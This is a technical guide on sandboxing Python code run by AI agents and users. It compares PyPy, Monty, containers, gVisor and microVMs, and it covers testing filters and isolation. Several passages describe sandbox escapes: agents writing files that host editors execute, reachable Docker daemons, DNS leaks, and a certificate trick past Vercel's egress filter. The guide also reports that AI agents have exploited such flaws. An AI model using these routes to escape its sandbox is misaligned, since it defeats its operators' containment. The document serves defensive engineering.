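PyPy, an alternative Python interpreter, had a sandbox in which an outer program controlled all input and output. When a script opened a file, the sandboxed interpreter wrote the name of the operation and its arguments to a pipe, then waited. The outer program read the request and either refused it or returned the contents of a real or invented file. It also made up the number that identified the open file. The outer program could also limit memory and running time.

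This makes introspection almost harmless. A script could follow any chain of attributes to the function that opens files, but calling it would only send another request to the outer program. PyPy's developers therefore placed no restrictions on the Python language, and they point to the story of pysandbox to explain why.

PyPy's developers also explained why they hadn't done the same with CPython. Scripts can crash CPython in many obscure ways, and a determined attacker can turn almost any crash into an exploit. They considered their own interpreter much harder to crash because a program generates its C code, which leaves less code to trust. They called the result "fully secure", though in the same document they accepted that an attack was possible in theory.

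PyPy's sandbox is not a sensible choice for new work. The documentation labels it old and unmaintained, most built-in modules don't work in it, and its developers tested it only with Python 2. They were working on a replacement in 2019. Monty uses the same approach of pausing a script and passing its requests to the host.

### Start-up times and other costs

Published start-up times vary mostly because people measure different things. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long a sandbox takes to become ready when the code needs large packages. They used pandas, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the language-processing library NLTK.

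| What starts | Time | Measured or given by |
|---|---|---|
| A process under Sandlock, running `echo` | About 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| A Docker container | 195 ms, or about 260 ms | Pydantic; Wang and Zheng |
| A Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms | Wang and Zheng, without a measurement |
| A gVisor sandbox | About 200 ms | Wang and Zheng, without a measurement |
| A hosted sandbox service | 1 second or more | Pydantic |
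| Pyodide | 2.8 seconds | Pydantic |
| A sandbox restored with one package already in memory | 0.29–0.42 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| A fresh sandbox that imports one package from disk | 1.00–7.28 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| A container that the host must first download, with all three packages | 17.4 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |

Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15 of the 17.4 seconds. For code that needs large libraries, having the packages already loaded therefore matters more than the choice between a container and a microVM. Sivaraman and colleagues found that restoring a saved sandbox takes about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds for each megabyte of memory, so a 32-megabyte snapshot should take about 0.42 seconds.

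It is hard to know in advance which packages to load. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that the agent imported new packages after its first step in 30.8 per cent of them. This is easier for a host with a list of permitted modules, because it can load exactly those beforehand. The shop's scripts call only `column` and `mean`, so their sandbox needs no packages.

Stronger isolation can also break ordinary tools. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers on 23 tests of everyday capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 each, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the comparison, so its high score is weak evidence that it beats the others. The more useful finding is that even the best two each failed four tests.

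### n8n's two modes

n8n can run the scripts in its Python Code node in two ways. In internal mode, the main program starts the Python runner as a second process under the same user account. n8n's documentation calls this "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner works in a separate container next to the main program.

The severity of two sandbox flaws from 2026 depended on this choice. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), January's flaw put the whole installation at risk only in internal mode. GitLab records that the advisory for CVE-2026-25115 recommends a lower severity where the runner is external.

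An escape can still do harm in external mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494*, an attacker in the external runner might read or interfere with other tasks there. If one runner serves several users, a script that escapes can wait for the next user's data. Sivaraman and colleagues avoid this by creating a new container for each request and destroying it afterwards.

n8n also recommends hardening the container. Its *Harden task runners* page advises administrators to run it under an account with no privileges, make its files read-only apart from a small temporary folder, and use an image without a command shell. Another recommendation is to block certain system files in which Linux exposes the environment variables of running processes. These files are one reason why the empty environment in the shop's example isn't enough. A process can often read the variables of another process that belongs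 to the same user.

Despite the warning, n8n's settings page still lists internal mode as the default, so an administrator who changes nothing gets the weaker arrangement. n8n's developers have deprecated internal mode and plan to remove it. They accept it as a way to save hosting costs only on isolated installations that hold trusted or mock data.

### Keeping passwords and keys elsewhere

An escape is most damaging when the process holds credentials for other systems. Cohen and Fogel list three automation platforms (n8n, Airflow and Retool) that evaluate users' expressions in the same process that holds the encryption key for stored passwords. Encrypting the passwords doesn't help there, because code that controls the process can also get the key. In n8n, a single key from an environment variable decrypts all the passwords.

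The shop can avoid the problem by having its server log in to the database, read the two permitted columns and send only the numbers to the script's process. A script that takes over that process gets the prices and quantities it was already allowed to read.

Some scripts need to contact a service that requires a key. The host can send their requests through a proxy that adds the key after each request leaves the sandbox, so the scripts never have it. *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a firewall that does this in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service that runs code in microVMs.

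*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps the keys in a second virtual machine, which the processor's hardware protects from both the agent's machine and the host. All of the agent's file and network requests go through this second machine, which checks and logs them. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, network throughput fell by 51 to 70 per cent, while most other overheads stayed under 15 per cent. The slower network would hardly affect scripts that exchange small amounts of data.

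A proxy prevents a script from stealing a key, but the script can still misuse the key by sending any request the proxy accepts. The key should therefore have as few permissions as possible. A hostile script gains little from a key that only allows reading exchange rates.

### Whether a small interpreter is enough

Pydantic introduced Monty in an article titled "you probably don't need a full sandbox". It argues there for starting from nothing, and points out that locking down a whole virtual machine or container instead means dealing with different isolation tools on each operating system. Monty is also easier to adopt because it is a 4.5-megabyte package that needs no Docker installation or outside service.

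Some of the article's other arguments are weaker. It emphasizes Monty's short start-up time, but in its own example, an agent that compares the weather in London and Paris, the whole task took 9.1 seconds. Starting a Docker container once would have added about 2 per cent. Start-up time matters more to a host that evaluates thousands of small formulas without calling a model. The article also states that a CPython process can't be saved and resumed, yet Sivaraman and colleagues restore sandboxes with Python packages already in memory. Monty still has an advantage in snapshot size, with a few kilobytes against their tens of megabytes.

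Other developers want a boundary outside the language, whichever interpreter is used. Cohen and Fogel hold that a syntax filter can't be the main boundary. Wang and Zheng, whose own tool is a lightweight process sandbox, write that for hostile code from many customers "a microVM remains the right answer". gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a principle used at Google that a system should have two layers of protection that take different exploits to break. gVisor's developers design the outer layer assuming that an attacker already controls the inner one. An interpreter alone doesn't meet this standard, because one memory error can be enough to break it, as the first Monty contest showed.

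Pydantic's position is reasonable when the code comes from a company's own staff, or from a model that reads only trusted text, and the scripts call a few narrow functions. If the worker process also holds nothing valuable, an attacker would need a rare interpreter bug and would gain very little from it. Stronger isolation is easier to justify when strangers can submit code as often as they like, when the code comes from a model that reads web pages or customers' files, when several customers share a machine, or when an escape would expose valuable keys. A host that needs pandas can't use Monty for the whole job in any case.

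The two approaches also work together, since a host can run Monty inside a container.

An inner layer can also detect things that the operating system can't. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether language models could repair neural networks by editing their numbers, mostly without running them. An operating-system sandbox restricted files and blocked nearly all network access, but it couldn't distinguish permitted arithmetic from running a neural network, which was forbidden. A modified version of NumPy inside each process therefore recorded the calculations. Automated checks quarantined 39 of 312 runs. Nobody had reviewed those runs when the paper came out, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

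### When the outer layer fails

Outer layers also have flaws. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, AI agents have exploited bugs and configuration mistakes to escape from containers and virtual machines. Other failures don't involve an escape in the usual sense.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven flaws in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In several of the flaws, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, as its sandbox allowed. A program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor, later treated the file as trusted settings and ran a command from it.

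Other flaws in the series resemble the failures of language filters. One sandbox permitted every operating system feature that its list didn't forbid. Another tool approved commands by name without checking their arguments, although some arguments can make a harmless-looking command dangerous. Three of the agents could reach Docker's background service, which has more privileges than the agents have.

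Cursor's and Codex's developers fixed the flaws in their products. Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity findings because it considered them hard to exploit, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch them. Pillar Security, which published the research, sells a product for monitoring such agents, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. But the fixes and a reward from OpenAI are good evidence that the flaws were real.

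This kind of attack poses little risk to the shop as long as the shop accepts only a number from each script. If scripts start to produce files, the shop should choose the file names and folders itself and keep the files away from programs that might run their contents.

Network restrictions are also difficult to get right. According to Vercel, a Vercel Sandbox can contact any internet address by default, but the host can limit it to approved sites. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the filter runs outside the microVM, where a script can't change it. The filter checks the site's name at the start of an encrypted connection and then normally lets the traffic through without decrypting it.

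In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a way around this filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how a specially made certificate could cause an approved server to send data to an attacker's server, even though the sandbox itself contacted only the approved server. Vercel had no patch at the time, and AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. Vercel had run a contest covering leaks of this kind, with a million-dollar prize fund, that was due to end by 1 September. The flaw appeared to be old, so the contestants had probably missed it.

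Docker Sandboxes had two simpler gaps, both published in June 2026 with a severity of 5.7. The first, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), was that its list of approved sites covered web traffic but not name lookups, which can carry a small amount of data in the name itself. The second, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), appeared only after a restart, because Docker blocked one kind of network message when it created a network but not when it rebuilt it.

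### Testing each layer separately

The shop should test its filter and its isolation separately, because in a combined test one layer can hide the failure of the other.

Tests of the filter can begin with published flaws. Each test should use the same Python feature as the flaw but do something harmless, such as print a class name. The tests should cover text formatting, the `obj` attribute of exceptions, generator frames, attribute patterns in `match` statements and parameters that share a guard's name. Flaws in other tools are worth including, since text formatting alone has caused trouble in at least three sandboxes. Each test should also check the reason for the refusal, because a test that fails due to a typo would otherwise count as a success.

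The next test checks that the filter refuses every node type it doesn't list. This code does so for the price checker:

```python
for kind in list(vars(ast).values()):
    if isinstance(kind, type) and issubclass(kind, ast.AST) and kind not in NODES:
        try:
            check(kind.__new__(kind))
        except ValueError:
            continue
        print("accepted:", kind.__name__)
```

The test creates an empty node of each unlisted type and passes it to `check`. If the checker is working, the test prints nothing. n8n's JavaScript filter, which let 47 unhandled types through, would have failed a test like this. The shop should also place each unlisted node inside a permitted one, for example as an argument of a call to `sum`, because a filter that doesn't examine arguments would pass the simpler test.

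The shop should rerun these tests whenever it upgrades Python or a library. It should also save a list of each permitted node's fields and compare it with the new version's list, because the loop above can't detect a new field on an old node, such as the one Python 3.15 added for lazy imports.

A filter that blocks everything would pass all of these tests, so the shop should also run the real formulas it set aside while writing the allowlist, and use a fresh sample for each new model.

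To test the isolation, the shop should switch the filter off and run scripts that try to do forbidden things directly:

| The script should fail to | But it should be able to |
|---|---|
| Read a marker file in the server's folder | Read the prices that the host supplied |
| Find a fake password planted in the server's environment | Read a harmless variable that the host set |
| Contact an unapproved test server, or look up its name | Contact an approved server, if it needs one |
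| Use 10 gigabytes of memory | Use 10 megabytes |
| Run forever, or start hundreds of processes | Finish a one-second calculation |
| Find a file that an earlier script left behind | Write a temporary file and read it back |

The right-hand column is needed because a script that never started would also fail everything in the left-hand column. Wang and Zheng paired most of their ten checks this way, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten. The Docker flaw is a good reason to repeat the network tests after a restart.

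The test must use the same configuration as the real service. gVisor, for instance, has a command for quick trials that lets the sandbox read all of the host's files. A tester who used it would find a leak that the real service might not have. The categories in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* are useful for sorting the results because they distinguish full escapes, leaks of the host's files, and data sent out against the rules.

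### What a perfect score can show

STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs in its test, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each program had an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance of blocking all 470 would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁷⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.64 per cent. At any higher rate, blocking all 470 would be even less likely, so 0.64 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

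For a service that runs 10,000 programs like these a day, the test is therefore compatible with as many as 64 failures a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the researchers would have needed about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Even 0.64 per cent is probably too low a limit, because the 470 programs were variations on 164 exercises and 12 kinds of weakness, so they weren't independent. If programs based on the same exercise always had the same result, there would be at most 164 independent trials, and the limit would rise to 1.8 per cent. If only the kind of weakness mattered, there would be 12 trials, and the limit would be 22 per cent. The right limit is probably somewhere in between.

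The calculation also holds only if future programs come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker doesn't pick programs at random. Once they find one that works, they can keep sending it and succeed every time, whatever the average success rate was in the test.

The same arithmetic works better for false rejections, because staff aren't trying to write formulas that the filter rejects. If the filter accepts all 100 formulas in a random sample of new ones, the shop can be fairly confident that the filter rejects fewer than 3 per cent of such formulas.

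### Choosing a filter, an interpreter and isolation

The right combination depends mainly on who can influence the code and what they would gain from an escape. If a model's input includes text from outsiders, the host should count those outsiders among the code's authors. The rows below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and a host that fits two of them should follow the lower one.

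| Author of the code | Value at risk | Filter | Interpreter | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff, writing formulas | Low: a wrong answer or a stalled process | Allowlist of expressions, names and calls | CPython, or a small tree interpreter | Separate process with time and memory limits |
| Own model, reading only trusted text | Moderate: ordinary business data | Allowlist, with functions that check their arguments | Monty if scripts need no packages, otherwise CPython | Separate process without keys or network; a container for CPython |
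| Own analysts or model, needing pandas | Moderate to high: private data | A light filter to catch mistakes early | CPython | Container with gVisor, or a microVM, holding only the permitted data and no network |
| Own model, reading outsiders' text | High: customer data, or the power to send messages | Allowlist, narrow tools and a limit on retries | Monty or CPython | Fresh container with gVisor, or a microVM, for each task; keys behind a proxy |
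| Coding agent on a developer's computer | High: source code and keys to other machines | Of little use, since the agent needs general tools | CPython and other ordinary tools | MicroVM with approved sites only; a person reviews files before host programs use them |
| Strangers, or customers who share a machine | Very high: other customers' data and keys | Allowlist as an extra layer only | Either | MicroVM for each customer or task, destroyed afterwards; no keys inside |
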